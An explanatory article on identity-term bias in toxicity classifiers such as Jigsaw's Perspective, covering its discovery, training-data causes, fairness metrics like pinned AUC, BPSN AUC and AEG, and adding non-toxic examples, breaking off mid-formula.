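# Reducing identity bias in deployed toxicity classifiers: added training data, threshold changes and checks between versions

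## What toxicity classifiers do and why identity words raise their scores

A toxicity classifier is a program that reads a comment and returns a number between 0 and 1, an estimate of how likely readers are to find the comment toxic. News sites, gaming platforms and social networks use these scores to hide comments, sort them for human moderators, or warn people before they post. Many classifiers wrongly give high scores to harmless comments that contain identity terms (words that name a social group, such as "gay", "Muslim" or "deaf") for groups that people often attack online. As a result, members of these groups may have more trouble than others when they write about their own lives.

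Most public evidence on this fault and on attempts to fix it concerns Perspective, a free classifier that Google's Jigsaw unit has offered to websites since 2017.

### From rated comments to a decision

Developers build a toxicity classifier by collecting comments, paying people to rate them, and running a training procedure that adjusts the classifier until its scores come close to the ratings. *Ex Machina* (Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon, 2016) describes the project from which Perspective grew. The researchers started with 63 million comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles, and paid crowd workers to rate 115,737 of them. At least ten workers per comment judged whether it contained a personal attack or harassment. Their agreement was only moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.45, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the level expected by chance.

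Because raters disagree, the meaning of a score depends on how the developers turn ratings into labels. Suppose seven out of ten raters call a comment an attack. If the developers label it an attack, the trained classifier estimates the probability that most raters would call a comment an attack. If they label it 0.7, the classifier estimates the share of raters who would. Neither number measures how bad the comment is. Rieder and Skop (2021), in *The fabrics of machine moderation*, similarly note that a comment Perspective scores at 0.9 need not be a worse insult than one it scores at 0.7. Jigsaw scaled Perspective's scores against a collection that was half toxic and half non-toxic, as Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*. On a site where toxic comments are rare, far fewer than 80% of the comments that score 0.8 should therefore turn out to be toxic.

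A platform turns scores into decisions by setting a threshold and acting on comments that score above it. A false positive is a non-toxic comment that the classifier flags. In *Conversation—AI*, a set of slides on Jigsaw's work, Vasserman gave the example "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today", which scored 0.82, so a site with a threshold of 0.8 would act on it. A false negative is a toxic comment that the classifier misses. "You should be made into a lamp", an allusion to the Holocaust that people had sent to journalists, scored 0.04 in MIT Technology Review's *It’s Easy to Slip Toxic Language Past Alphabet’s Toxic-Comment Detector* (2017), and would pass at any threshold a site is likely to choose. The false positive rate is the share of non-toxic comments that the classifier flags, and the false negative rate is the share of toxic comments that it misses. As the threshold rises,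 the false positive rate falls or stays the same, and the false negative rate rises or stays the same.

Developers also want a measure that does not depend on the threshold, and the usual one is AUC ("area under the curve"). It is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen non-toxic one. If two toxic comments score 0.9 and 0.4, and two non-toxic ones score 0.6 and 0.1, there are four pairs of one toxic and one non-toxic comment. The toxic comment scores higher in three of them, so the AUC is 0.75. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and random scoring gives 0.5 on average.

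### Perspective

Jigsaw released Perspective on 23 February 2017. The project began, according to Rieder and Skop, with a meeting between its developers and women targeted by the Gamergate harassment campaign, and its stated worry was that abuse drives people out of conversations. Perspective therefore defined a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and will probably drive the reader out of the conversation, as Nieman Lab's *This tool from Google parent Alphabet tries to tackle toxic comments* (2017) reported at launch. Hartmann and colleagues note that the instructions to raters were looser and let them mark a comment as toxic for rudeness alone, whether or not they expected anyone to leave.

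Perspective's first partners were the New York Times, the Guardian, the Economist and Wikipedia. According to Google's *When computers learn to swear*, moderators at the Times read an average of 11,000 comments a day before publication, so the paper could open only about a tenth of its articles to comments. Publishers send Perspective a text, get a score back and decide how to use it. The service spread far beyond newspapers, and Jigsaw (2021) reported 500 million requests a day. Researchers adopted it partly because it was free and fast. They used it to measure abuse on social networks and to filter the text companies use to train language models.

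Perspective closes on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes the closure to evolving AI capabilities and lower demand for a standalone tool. Jigsaw offers no help with migration.

### What outsiders found in 2017

Perspective had a public demonstration page where anyone could score a sentence, and within a day people found that identity words raised the scores. MIT Technology Review got 0.72 for "Jews are human" and 0.79 for "Few Muslims are a terrorist threat", but 0.21 for "The Holocaust never happened". In August, ConceptNet's blog post *You weren’t supposed to actually implement it, Google* compared sentences that differed in one word. "Christianity is a major world religion" scored 0.37, and the same sentence about Islam scored 0.66. A suggestion to get Italian food scored 0.09, and one to get Mexican food scored 0.29.

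The case that drew the most attention came in September, when Engadget's *Google’s comment-ranking system will be a hit with the alt-right* (2017) reported the results of a test by Jessamyn West, a librarian in Vermont. West had entered different self-descriptions into Perspective. "I am a gay black woman" scored 0.87, while "I am a man" scored lowest. Among the descriptions that mentioned a disability, "I am a woman who is deaf" scored highest. Engadget then tested other sentences and got 0.77 for "I am a black trans woman with HIV" and 0.89 for "I am a black sex worker". A Jigsaw spokesperson responded that Perspective was a work in progress and that the company expected false positives.

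People ran these tests by typing sentences until they found something odd, so the scores don't show how often the error occurs in real comments. The paired sentences are better evidence because only the group changes, so the difference in scores must come from the word. Some explanations given at the time were also wrong. The ConceptNet post included the assumption that Perspective was built on a particular word-representation tool, which its author withdrew after talking to the team. But Jigsaw did not dispute the fault. Vasserman listed the film festival sentence alongside "Being transgender is independent of sexual orientation", which scored 0.52, and "A Muslim is someone who follows or practices Islam", which scored 0.46. A site with a threshold of 0.8 would have stopped only the film festival sentence, while a threshold of 0.5 would also have stopped the one about being transgender.

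The fault persists in newer models than the one in which people first noticed it. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) tested three guardrails, language models that check text for harmful content, on sentences from the open web. Meta's Llama Guard flagged 38.1% of sentences that mentioned transgender people and 21.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard flagged 68.3% and 43.6%. These rates are high because at least one older filter had already flagged every sentence in the comparison, and a flag is not necessarily an error. However, two human annotators who read a separate selection of 500 sentences would not have removed 91.3% of those the guardrails flagged. That figure is probably somewhat too high, since the selection favoured sentences on which the systems disagreed. General-purpose language models make the same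 mistake when used as moderators. *Safety-Flag* (2026) includes a sentence about how hard and how freeing it was to come out to one's parents. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, two small open models, flagged it, but Gemma-2-9B did not.

### The imbalance in the training data

Jigsaw had checked for bad labels before launch and found the ratings accurate. After the complaints, it looked again. Google's *Pinpointing the Bias*, a teaching page for developers, reports that most training comments with identity terms for race, religion and gender were labeled "toxic", and that these labels were correct because people had used the terms mostly in abuse. The data had too few harmless sentences containing the same terms.

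Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, measured this in the 127,820 rated Wikipedia comments they used to train a model. "Gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments and 0.5% of all comments, or about 640 comments. If toxic comments made up about 9.6% of the training data, as they did in a test set from the same source, roughly 370 of those 640 were toxic. The last column below gives the same rough estimate of how often comments containing other terms were toxic.

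| Term | Share of toxic comments with the term | Share of all comments with the term | Estimated toxic share among comments with the term |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.50% | 58% |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.80% | 0.20% | 38% |
| muslim | 0.20% | 0.10% | 19% |
| islam | 0.10% | 0.08% | 12% |
| black | 0.70% | 0.60% | 11% |
| bisexual | 0.01% | 0.03% | 3% |

A classifier that looked only at the word "gay" and guessed "toxic" would therefore be right more often than wrong. Training adjusts a classifier to reduce errors on the examples it is given. The neural network that Dixon and colleagues used could in principle have told "I am a gay man" from an insult by the surrounding words, but there were so few harmless examples that ignoring those words barely increased its errors.

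Vasserman reported that the bias was worse in short comments. Toxic comments tended to be short, so a short comment containing "gay" resembled the toxic examples in both length and wording, and it had few other words to lower the score. Nearly all the sentences that outsiders typed when they discovered the bias in 2017 were under ten words long, where the bias was greatest. The same terms in a long comment would probably have raised the score less.

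The imbalance also explains why Jigsaw didn't catch the problem in ordinary testing. The faulty Wikipedia model had an AUC of 0.96 on the general test set. Only one comment in two hundred contains "gay", so even terrible performance on those comments barely affects the overall average. Jigsaw eventually addressed the problem by adding harmless text containing the affected terms to the training data.

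This explanation fits "gay" very well but "islam" badly. The word "islam" was only slightly more common in toxic comments than elsewhere, yet the ConceptNet sentence about Islam scored 0.66. This may be partly because Jigsaw trained Perspective on a larger, private collection, not just the public Wikipedia data. Nobody outside Jigsaw has seen that collection's word counts. The way the system represents words may also contribute. According to Rieder and Skop, the production version turned each word into a list of numbers derived from very large bodies of text, so that words with similar uses got similar numbers. A skew attached to one term could then spread to similarly used words, and so could associations already present in those texts. This is plausible, but the published evidence does not establish how much it contributed.

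### Raters, context and sampling

Ratings can also introduce bias, even if they were not the main problem with "gay". In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022) had three pools of American raters judge the same 25,500 news comments. One pool was African American, one was LGBTQ, and the control pool identified as neither. Among comments where the control pool and one of the other pools differed by at least one point on a four-point scale, 71% mentioned an identity, compared with about half of the comments on which the pools agreed exactly. Overall, LGBTQ raters were slightly more likely than the control pool to call a comment toxic, and African American raters did not differ significantly from it, which makes hiring different raters a less promising way to fix the scores. The control pool saw more toxicity only among the comments with wide disagreement, at 7.2%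 against 4.5% for the African American pool.

Missing context is a harder cause to fix. Wulczyn and colleagues gave their classifier only the text of the comment, partly so that other people could test it by typing in examples, as people did in 2017. The raters behind Perspective's main model also saw comments without the surrounding conversation. But a slur that members of a group use among themselves, or an insult quoted by somebody objecting to it, can have exactly the same wording as an attack, and a classifier given only that wording cannot be trained to tell them apart.

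The way developers select comments for rating may also contribute. Because abuse is rare, they look for it deliberately. Wulczyn and colleagues found personal attacks in 0.9% of a random sample of Wikipedia comments, but in 16.9% of comments that users had written around the time moderators blocked them for such attacks. They needed those extra examples, but the comments come from quarrels, where identity terms probably appear as insults more often than in everyday talk.

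Twitter's approach was similar. Yee, Schoenauer Sebag and colleagues (2022), in *A Keyword Based Approach to Understanding the Overpenalization of Marginalized Groups*, audited the company's model for "marginal abuse", or unpleasant tweets that do not break its rules. Twitter drew part of the training data from tweets that the current model had scored high or that users seemed likely to report. About 30% of those were abusive, compared with 2% in a random sample weighted by views. This sampling makes each new model's training data depend partly on the previous model's scores. It can also help correct errors, because the high-scoring tweets include the old model's false positives, which human raters can then label as harmless.

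### The same score in different uses

Dixon and colleagues distinguish unintended bias in a model from unfairness in its use. A model has unintended bias if it performs better on comments with some identity terms than on comments with others. Unfairness concerns how using the model affects people, and the same bias can affect them differently depending on the use. For example, a model might give every comment containing "gay" a high score. If a site removes high-scoring comments, its users can hardly discuss any topic that requires the word. If moderators review every comment before publication and start with the highest scores, comments containing "gay" may appear sooner, which disadvantages everyone else. If the moderators publish the whole batch at once, no author is disadvantaged.

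In 2021, Jigsaw described how The New York Times used Perspective both to order comments for its moderators and to approve those most likely to pass. A harmless comment with an inflated score may then miss the quick approval and wait for a human, the reverse of the delay in Dixon and colleagues' example. FACEIT, a gaming platform, used the toxicity score to warn or ban players, who could appeal to a human moderator. A false positive there can keep a player out of the game until the appeal succeeds. Jigsaw advised against moderation without human review because models always make some mistakes.

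Warnings shown before posting can also change what people say, though they look milder. In a controlled study of one such system, 40% of users changed their comment after the feedback. This is welcome when the comment is an insult, but a warning can also encourage people to remove a plain statement that they are gay or deaf.

When Twitter's model scored a tweet above the threshold, Twitter left the tweet on the site but stopped recommending it to people who did not follow the author. Twitter also used the scores to help rank replies. Yee and colleagues describe the resulting harm as reduced visibility, with fewer views and fewer new followers for the people affected. For a single tweet, this harm is smaller than that of deletion, but it is harder to notice because the tweet is still there. Its author may have no sign that anything happened and no decision to appeal.

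## Measuring identity-linked errors before changing the classifier

A platform that wants to reduce identity-linked errors has to measure them first, or it will have nothing to compare the next version with. It must decide which groups to examine, which comments to test on and which metric to use. Each decision affects the result, sometimes enough to make a biased classifier look fair.

### Choosing the groups

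Dixon and colleagues wrote a list of 51 identity terms by hand, including "gay", "deaf", "elderly" and "Canadian", and compared a classifier's errors on sentences containing each one. An identity group here is the set of comments that mention a social group, regardless of who wrote them, so a gay man's post about coming out and a stranger's remark about gay weddings belong to the same group. The test can show that a classifier makes more mistakes on comments about gay people, but not on comments written by them.

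To test for the latter, a platform would need demographic data about its authors, which Yee and colleagues did not use at Twitter. Companies struggle to get good data of this kind, users may object to a company collecting or inferring it, and guesses about someone's race or gender can rest on stereotypes.

People can only list the identity terms they think of, so Twitter searched its model's past mistakes for keywords instead. Words such as "black" and "white" also have many uses unrelated to people. Writers often refer to a group without using any listed term. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, give the examples "same-sex marriage" and "people who do not believe in any god". Human readers recognise these as references to a group, but a search for "gay" or "atheist" would miss them.

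TensorFlow's *Fairness Indicators*, the guidance that comes with Google's software for such tests, recommends examining as many groups as the product may affect, as well as combinations of groups, because a classifier can do well on comments about each race and each gender and still do badly on comments about Black women. The number of available comments limits how many groups and combinations can be tested. Yee and colleagues warn that their method finds the most widespread problems and can overlook serious ones in small communities, including people who belong to several marginalized groups at once.

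### Template sentences

To build a template test set, a program takes sentences with a gap and fills the gap with each identity term in turn. Dixon and colleagues built one with 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. With "deaf" in the gap, one non-toxic sentence reads "I am a deaf person, ask me anything", and one toxic sentence reads "deaf people are gross and universally terrible".

Templates take little work to produce, and nobody has to rate the sentences, because each is written to be plainly toxic or plainly harmless. Every term appears in the same sentences, so if one of them scores 0.2 with "Canadian" and 0.8 with "gay", the word must have caused the difference. Templates are therefore the best way to find out whether a classifier reacts to a word. They are much worse for predicting how often it will make mistakes on real comments, which are longer and less tidy. Borkan and colleagues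 tested two versions of Perspective on both templates and real comments, and found more bias on the real comments.

The results also depend on the wording of the templates. Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, trained a language model on the Wikipedia comments to detect toxicity. They tested it on five of Jigsaw's templates and on 43 rewordings with similar meanings, such as changing "is a" to "can be described as a". On the reworded sentences, the differences in false positive rates between identity terms, added up over all terms, were 25% smaller, and the differences in false negative rates were 127% larger. For one template, the terms differed more in false positives than in false negatives in the original wording, but the reverse was true in the rewordings. A platform that uses a single set of templates to pick the less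 biased of two classifiers could therefore pick the wrong one.

The set is also less varied than its size suggests. About 72,000 of the 75,700 sentences that Seshadri and colleagues used came from a single template, "[name] is a/an [adjective] [identity]", so a classifier's overall result mostly reflects how it handles that one pattern.

Jigsaw has since extended the approach beyond English. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a set of about 2 million sentences in 12 languages, built from templates written by native speakers. Testing in several languages matters because a classifier can handle a term well in English and badly in Korean.

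A test set can also produce a gap between groups if it contains harder sentences for some of them. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) tested four language models as hate speech classifiers on HateCheck, a published set of test sentences. One model, GLM-5.3-Flash, flagged 10.4% of the non-hateful sentences about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. However, 8 of its 13 false positives for Black people were reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some groups. When Wang and Song kept only the templates that HateCheck fills in for all seven groups, the model's excess for Black people shrank to 3.6 percentage points (95% interval 0.2 to 7.8). The errors on reclaimed slurs are real and harm people, but a platform that saw only the 10.4% might conclude that the model reacts to any mention of Black people and try to fix that instead of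 how it handles reclaimed slurs.

### Labeled comments from Civil Comments

The main alternative is to use comments that people actually posted. Civil Comments, which hosted comments for news sites, closed in 2017 and released its archive for research (*A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset*, 2023). Jigsaw had crowd workers rate 1.8 million of the comments for toxicity. Most comments had about ten raters, and some had more than a hundred.

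For 450,000 of the comments, raters also answered questions such as "What genders are referenced in the comment?" by choosing from a list. A comment's score for an identity is the share of its raters who saw a reference to that identity, and researchers usually include the comment in that identity's group if at least half did.

In the archive, the share of toxic comments varies with the group mentioned. About 8% of all comments were toxic, compared with 13.7% of those that mentioned women and 28.4% of those that mentioned gay or lesbian people. The template sentences don't vary this way, because half of the sentences for each term are toxic.

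The labels record whether a comment is toxic and whether it mentions a group. *Quantifying disparities in intimate partner violence* (2021), a paper on underreporting that also analyses these comments, points out that the labels do not record whom the abuse targets. For example, "Only an idiot would object to gay marriage" mentions gay people but insults people who oppose gay marriage. If a classifier misses this comment, the error still counts as missed abuse involving gay people.

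Another problem is that about three quarters of the comments in the archive were never labeled for identity. Some of them surely mention a group, so treating them all as background will make the comparison less accurate. Jigsaw also used models trained on earlier labels to choose some of the comments for identity labeling, so that raters would see identity content often. As a result, the labeled comments probably underrepresent unusual ways of referring to a group. Jigsaw also limited the list of identities to those it expected to appear often enough and raters to recognise reliably.

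Even an archive of this size can leave few comments per group. Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, drew a test set of 20,000 comments from it. Of these, 276 counted as mentioning white people, 129 gay or lesbian people and 83 Jewish people. Surana assigned each comment to the first identity it mentioned, so comments about several groups counted for only one. *Quantifying disparities in intimate partner violence* instead dropped comments that mentioned several identities of the same kind, such as both men and women. Both choices remove some evidence on combinations of identities.

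Finally, these are comments on news articles from 2017 or earlier. A gaming platform can use them to find out whether a classifier has a problem with the word "gay", but it can't learn much from them about how its own players use the word.

### Samples of live traffic

A platform can avoid this mismatch by labeling a sample of its own comments, but abuse and mentions of any particular group are both rare. In Yee and colleagues' random sample of 21,686 English tweets, 916 were abusive. If a term appeared in 0.5% of the sampled tweets, as "gay" did in the Wikipedia comments, about 108 would contain it, and perhaps only a handful of those would be abusive.

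Twitter therefore relied mainly on the same two kinds of sample it used for training data, with five people labeling each tweet. The random sample weighted by views is a good way to estimate how much abuse users see, but it may underrepresent false positives. If the classifier wrongly stops Twitter from recommending a tweet, the tweet probably gets fewer views and so is less likely to be sampled.

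The other sample over-represents tweets that the current model scored high, so its harmless tweets are not typical. A false positive rate computed from them will be too high, and the sample will contain little of the abuse that the model scored low. According to Yee and colleagues, the two kinds of sample together contained too many abusive tweets with a given keyword and too few harmless ones.

A company that sells or gives away a classifier also has the problem that the comments belong to its clients. Lees and colleagues compared candidate models for Perspective on 1.3 million labeled records drawn from text that websites had sent to the service, some of it translated. They considered this their most important test, but it included text only from clients that allowed Jigsaw to store it. A site that had turned storage off could not assume that the test set resembled its own comments.

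These tests have different weaknesses, so it makes sense to use more than one kind, as TensorFlow also recommends. If a problem with a word shows up in the template sentences but not in the platform's own comments, it may be real but rare on that platform, or the sample of comments may be too small to detect it.

### Error rates in a worked example

Later sections also use the following made-up example. A platform has labeled 10,000 background comments and 1,000 comments that mention one identity group, and acts on comments that score above 0.7.

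| | Background | Identity group |
|---|---|---|
| Non-toxic comments | 9,000 | 700 |
| Toxic comments | 1,000 | 300 |
| False positives | 180 | 84 |
| False positive rate | 2% | 12% |
| Misses | 300 | 45 |
| False negative rate | 30% | 15% |

A harmless comment is six times as likely to cross the threshold if it mentions the group. The platform also misses a smaller share of toxic comments that mention the group than of those that don't. Both differences would arise if the classifier gave higher scores to all comments that mention the group, harmless or toxic.

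Other rates from the same counts are less useful. The classifier flags 33.9% of the group's comments and 8.8% of the background, but part of that difference is justified because 30% of the group's comments are toxic, compared with 10% of the background's. The share of flags that are wrong understates the gap. It is 25% for the group (84 of 339) and 20% for the background (180 of 880). These figures are close because a larger share of the group's comments are toxic, which adds correct flags to its total. A platform that reviews only flagged comments, the kind of check that takes the least work, would see the 25% and the 20% and could easily miss the sixfold difference in false positive rates.

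TensorFlow recommends measuring the false positive rate when a flag has unpleasant consequences for the person who wrote the text, as it usually does in moderation. It also recommends measuring the false negative rate, since missed abuse can also cause harm.

With dozens of groups, people want a single number. Dixon and colleagues proposed the equality difference, which adds up how far each term's error rate lies from the overall rate:

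False positive equality difference = Σ |FPR − FPRₜ|

FPR is the false positive rate on the whole test set, FPRₜ is the rate on comments containing the term t, and the sum runs over all terms. The false negative equality difference is the same sum with false negative rates. In the example, the overall false positive rate is 264 out of 9,700, or 2.7%, so the group adds 9.3 percentage points to the false positive sum. The overall false negative rate is 345 out of 1,300, or 26.5%, so the group adds 11.5 points to the false negative sum.

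Summing the absolute differences between each term's false positive rate and the average is easy, but it discards a lot of information. One term with a rate 20 points from the average contributes as much as ten terms that are each 2 points away, and a rate below the average counts the same as one equally far above it. The sum also grows with the number of terms, so results from different lists are not comparable, and it depends on the classifier's threshold. Dixon and colleagues used, for each classifier, the threshold at which its false positive and false negative rates were equal on the general test set. This is reasonable for research, but few platforms would choose their threshold that way.

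### Pinned AUC and the problem with it

Jigsaw's clients chose their own thresholds, and some used the scores only to sort comments, so its researchers wanted a measure of bias that needed no threshold. The obvious candidate was AUC, computed separately for each group.

Dixon and colleagues used simulated scores to show that calculating AUC separately for each group can miss bias. They imagined comments containing "tall", "average" or "short" and a classifier that gave much higher scores to every comment with "short", toxic or not. The AUC was 0.93 within each group because toxic comments still usually scored higher than harmless ones in the same group. On the combined comments it was only 0.79, because harmless comments with "short" scored higher than many toxic comments with "tall". But the combined figure doesn't show which group is affected.

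They proposed pinned AUC as a solution. It is the AUC on a mixture of a group's comments and an equal number drawn from the full test set. In the simulation, it was 0.84 for "tall" and "average" and 0.79 for "short", correctly singling out "short".

The same researchers and Daniel Borkan later warned in *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019) that the metric can hide biases unless the shares of toxic and non-toxic comments are carefully controlled. Counting pairs shows why. An AUC is the share of pairs of one toxic and one non-toxic comment in which the classifier scores the toxic comment higher. The mixture contains four kinds of pairs, since each comment can come from the group or from the rest. The table gives their shares when 10% of the other comments are toxic, as in the worked example. For simplicity, it assumes that the other half of the mixture contains no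 comments from the group.

| Toxic comment from | Non-toxic comment from | Share of pairs if 10% of the group is toxic | Share of pairs if 30% of the group is toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | Background | 25% | 14% |
| Background | Group | 25% | 11% |
| Group | Background | 25% | 42% |
| Group | Group | 25% | 33% |

Inflated scores for harmless comments about the group reduce ordering accuracy most in the second row, where those comments are paired with toxic background comments. Suppose the classifier correctly orders only 76% of these pairs, 99% of those in the third row and 95% of the rest. Pinned AUC is then 0.91 if 10% of the group's comments are toxic and 0.95 if 30% are, even though the classifier is equally biased in both cases.

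This flaw is serious because comments that mention frequently attacked groups are more often toxic, so the metric would overstate a classifier's performance most on the groups for which bias is most likely. The flaw did not affect the template sentences, since half of the sentences for each term are toxic, but it would have distorted any comparison on Civil Comments.

### Separate AUCs and the average equality gap

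Borkan and colleagues proposed reporting the different kinds of pairs separately instead of averaging them. In their metric names, "positive" means toxic, "negative" means non-toxic, and "subgroup" means the identity group.

- Subgroup AUC uses toxic and non-toxic comments from the identity group. A low value means that the classifier is bad at telling abuse from harmless speech when the group comes up.
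- BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) uses toxic background comments and non-toxic comments from the group. A low value warns of false positives for the group.
- BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) uses non-toxic background comments and toxic comments from the group. A low value warns of missed abuse involving the group.

Suppose three toxic background comments score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and three non-toxic comments from the group score 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2. BPSN AUC is the share of the nine toxic/non-toxic pairs in which the toxic comment scores higher. The toxic comments at 0.9 and 0.8 score higher than all three non-toxic ones, which gives six correct pairs. The toxic comment at 0.6 scores higher than the ones at 0.5 and 0.2 but lower than the one at 0.7, so eight of the nine pairs are correct and the BPSN AUC is 0.89. Because of the one wrong pair, no threshold separates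 these six comments perfectly. A threshold below 0.7 flags the non-toxic comment at 0.7, and any higher threshold misses the toxic comment at 0.6.

A BPSN AUC can be low because the group's harmless comments score too high or because the toxic background comments score too low. The background changes little from one group to the next, so low scores on its toxic comments reduce the figure for every group. A value of 0.85 therefore means little by itself, but it is a warning if most other groups are at 0.95.

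These AUCs react only when scores shift far enough to put comments in the wrong order. To detect smaller shifts, Borkan and colleagues added the average equality gap, or AEG, which compares comments with the same label. For non-toxic comments it is

AEG = ½ − P(a random non-toxic background comment scores higher than a random non-toxic comment from the group)

Toxic comments have a matching AEG. If the group's comments tend to score neither higher nor lower than the background's, the probability is one half and the AEG is 0. The AEG is 0.5 if every comment from the group scores higher than every background comment with the same label, and −0.5 if every one scores lower.

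Suppose we compare the three harmless group comments from before, which scored 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2, with three harmless background comments that scored 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1. The background comment scores higher in two of the nine pairs, so the AEG is 0.5 − 0.22, or 0.28. The group's harmless comments score too high, although all of them might still be below the threshold.

Borkan and colleagues use "negative AEG" to mean the AEG for non-toxic comments, whether or not the number is below zero. For toxic comments, they give both a probability formula and an integral formula, which have opposite signs. Their published results follow the probability formula, as do the figures below.

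### What each metric detects

To compare the metrics, Borkan and colleagues simulated seven groups whose scores differed from the background in known ways.

| Simulated difference from the background | Subgroup AUC | BPSN AUC | BNSP AUC | AEG, toxic | AEG, non-toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. All scores slightly higher | 1.0 | 0.99 | 1.0 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| B. All scores much higher | 1.0 | 0.76 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
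| C. As B, but with many more toxic comments | 1.0 | 0.76 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| D. All scores much lower | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.77 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| E. Toxic and non-toxic scores closer together | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.99 | −0.48 | 0.48 |
| F. Scores more spread out, without overlap | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | −0.02 | 0.02 |
| G. Scores more spread out, with overlap | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.03 | −0.03 |

Case B corresponds to the false positives that people noticed in Perspective in 2017. BPSN AUC drops to 0.76, while subgroup AUC stays at 1.0 because the ordering within the group is still perfect. Case C has the same shift but a very different share of toxic comments. Every metric is the same as in Case B, although pinned AUC would have changed.

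Case A is the one where the AEG is useful, because the AUCs hardly move: one well-placed threshold could still separate nearly all toxic comments from nearly all harmless ones. But the AEGs are already at 0.42 in case A, close to their maximum of 0.5, so they can barely rise between A and B and don't show well how bad a large shift is. Even a small shift like the one in A changes whose comments wait longer if moderators read them in order of score, but it may change nothing if the platform acts only above a threshold far from the affected scores.

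In case E, the classifier scores the group's toxic comments too low and the harmless ones too high, so the two AEGs have opposite signs. This could happen if people write about the group in vocabulary that was rare in the training data. A different threshold for the group would not help much here, though it could in case B.

None of the metrics detects case F. Suppose the toxic background comments score between 0.7 and 0.8, and the group's toxic comments are evenly spread between 0.6 and 0.9. If all harmless comments score below 0.5, every AUC is perfect, and the AEG for toxic comments is 0 because the group's scores lie above and below the background's equally often. With a threshold of 0.65, the platform would miss a sixth of the toxic comments that mention the group and none of the toxic background comments. An AEG of 0 guarantees equal error rates only at some threshold, which may not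 be the one the platform uses.

### Error rates at the threshold in use

The same problem affects the AUCs. Suppose harmless background comments score between 0.1 and 0.3, harmless comments about the group are evenly spread between 0.3 and 0.5, and all toxic comments score above 0.6. BPSN AUC is then 1.0. But a platform using a threshold of 0.4 would flag half of the harmless comments about the group and no harmless background comments. Borkan and colleagues acknowledge that their metrics do not ensure similar results at every threshold, and they leave choosing good thresholds to future work.

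The worked example also shows how loosely the two kinds of measurement are connected. At the threshold of 0.7, 70% of the toxic background comments score above it and 88% of the group's harmless comments do not. Pairing a comment from each of these sets gives 61.6% of all pairs, and these are certainly in the right order. Pairing missed background abuse with the group's false positives gives another 3.6%, which are certainly in the wrong order or tied at the threshold. We can't tell the order of the remaining pairs from the counts, so the BPSN AUC could be anywhere from about 0.62 to 0.96 with exactly the same errors.

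Similar objections to AUC come from other fields. When two groups' error curves cross, a classifier can be better for one group at one threshold and better for the other group at another. *ABROCA Distributions For Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (2024) explains that these differences partly cancel out when the groups' AUCs are compared. In *The Misuse of AUC*, Kwegyir-Aggrey, Gerchick and colleagues (2023) criticize the validation of high-stakes risk assessments more broadly, arguing that comparing models by AUC leaves out thresholds and statistical uncertainty, and hides choices that policymakers should make. For a toxicity classifier, the hidden choice is how many harmless comments a platform is willing to flag to catch one more toxic one.

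This happened with real comments in Surana's experiment. Surana trained one classifier with extra weight on rare groups. For comments that mention white people, the BPSN AUC rose substantially, from 0.780 with ordinary training to 0.884. But the gap between the group's error rate and the background's at a threshold of 0.5 grew slightly, from 19.9 to 21.7 percentage points, and the share of harmless comments that scored above 0.9 rose from 0.5% to 10.4%.

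Both results are possible because most harmless comments in the group got lower scores, which put more pairs in the right order, while a minority got extremely high ones. A site that automatically removes comments scoring above 0.9 would have removed more of these harmless comments by adopting the classifier with the better BPSN AUC. However, the published percentages imply only about 183 harmless comments in this group, so the increase was from about 1 comment to about 19.

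Threshold-free metrics remain useful to developers whose clients use different thresholds and to sites that sort comments by score. They can also reveal problems that would appear if a platform changed its threshold. A platform that acts at a threshold of 0.7 should still compute its error rates there, and preferably at a few nearby values, because the rates can change quickly where many comments have similar scores.

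It should also compute how uncertain those rates are. In the worked example, 84 false positives among 700 harmless comments give a 95% interval of about 10% to 15%, clearly above the background's 2%. With 8 false positives among 70 comments, the interval would run from about 6% to 21%. That is enough to show a problem, but probably not to tell later whether a new version has halved it. Too little data can also make AEG imprecise. At Twitter, Yee and colleagues found its intervals so wide that it added little to the AUCs.

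The remedy is to label more comments about the group. The group's error rates stay accurate if the platform picks these comments at random from all those that mention the group, but not if it picks them by the classifier's score. Even with random selection, the test set as a whole no longer resembles the site.

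## Adding non-toxic examples to the training data

If a classifier gives high scores to "gay" because most of its training comments with that word were abusive, developers can add harmless text that contains the word and retrain the classifier. Adding examples in this way is a form of data augmentation. It requires no change to the classifier's design and no information about who wrote the comments. In published tests, it worked fairly well on template sentences and much less well on real tweets.

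### Balancing by term and length

For each identity term, Dixon and colleagues calculated what share of the training comments containing it were toxic, broken down by comment length, and compared this with the training set as a whole. For the terms with the most disproportionate toxic shares, they added non-toxic text until the share matched that of the whole set at each length. They did not remove or relabel any comments.

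If N training comments contain a term, T of them are toxic, and the target share is p, then

Examples to add = T/p − N

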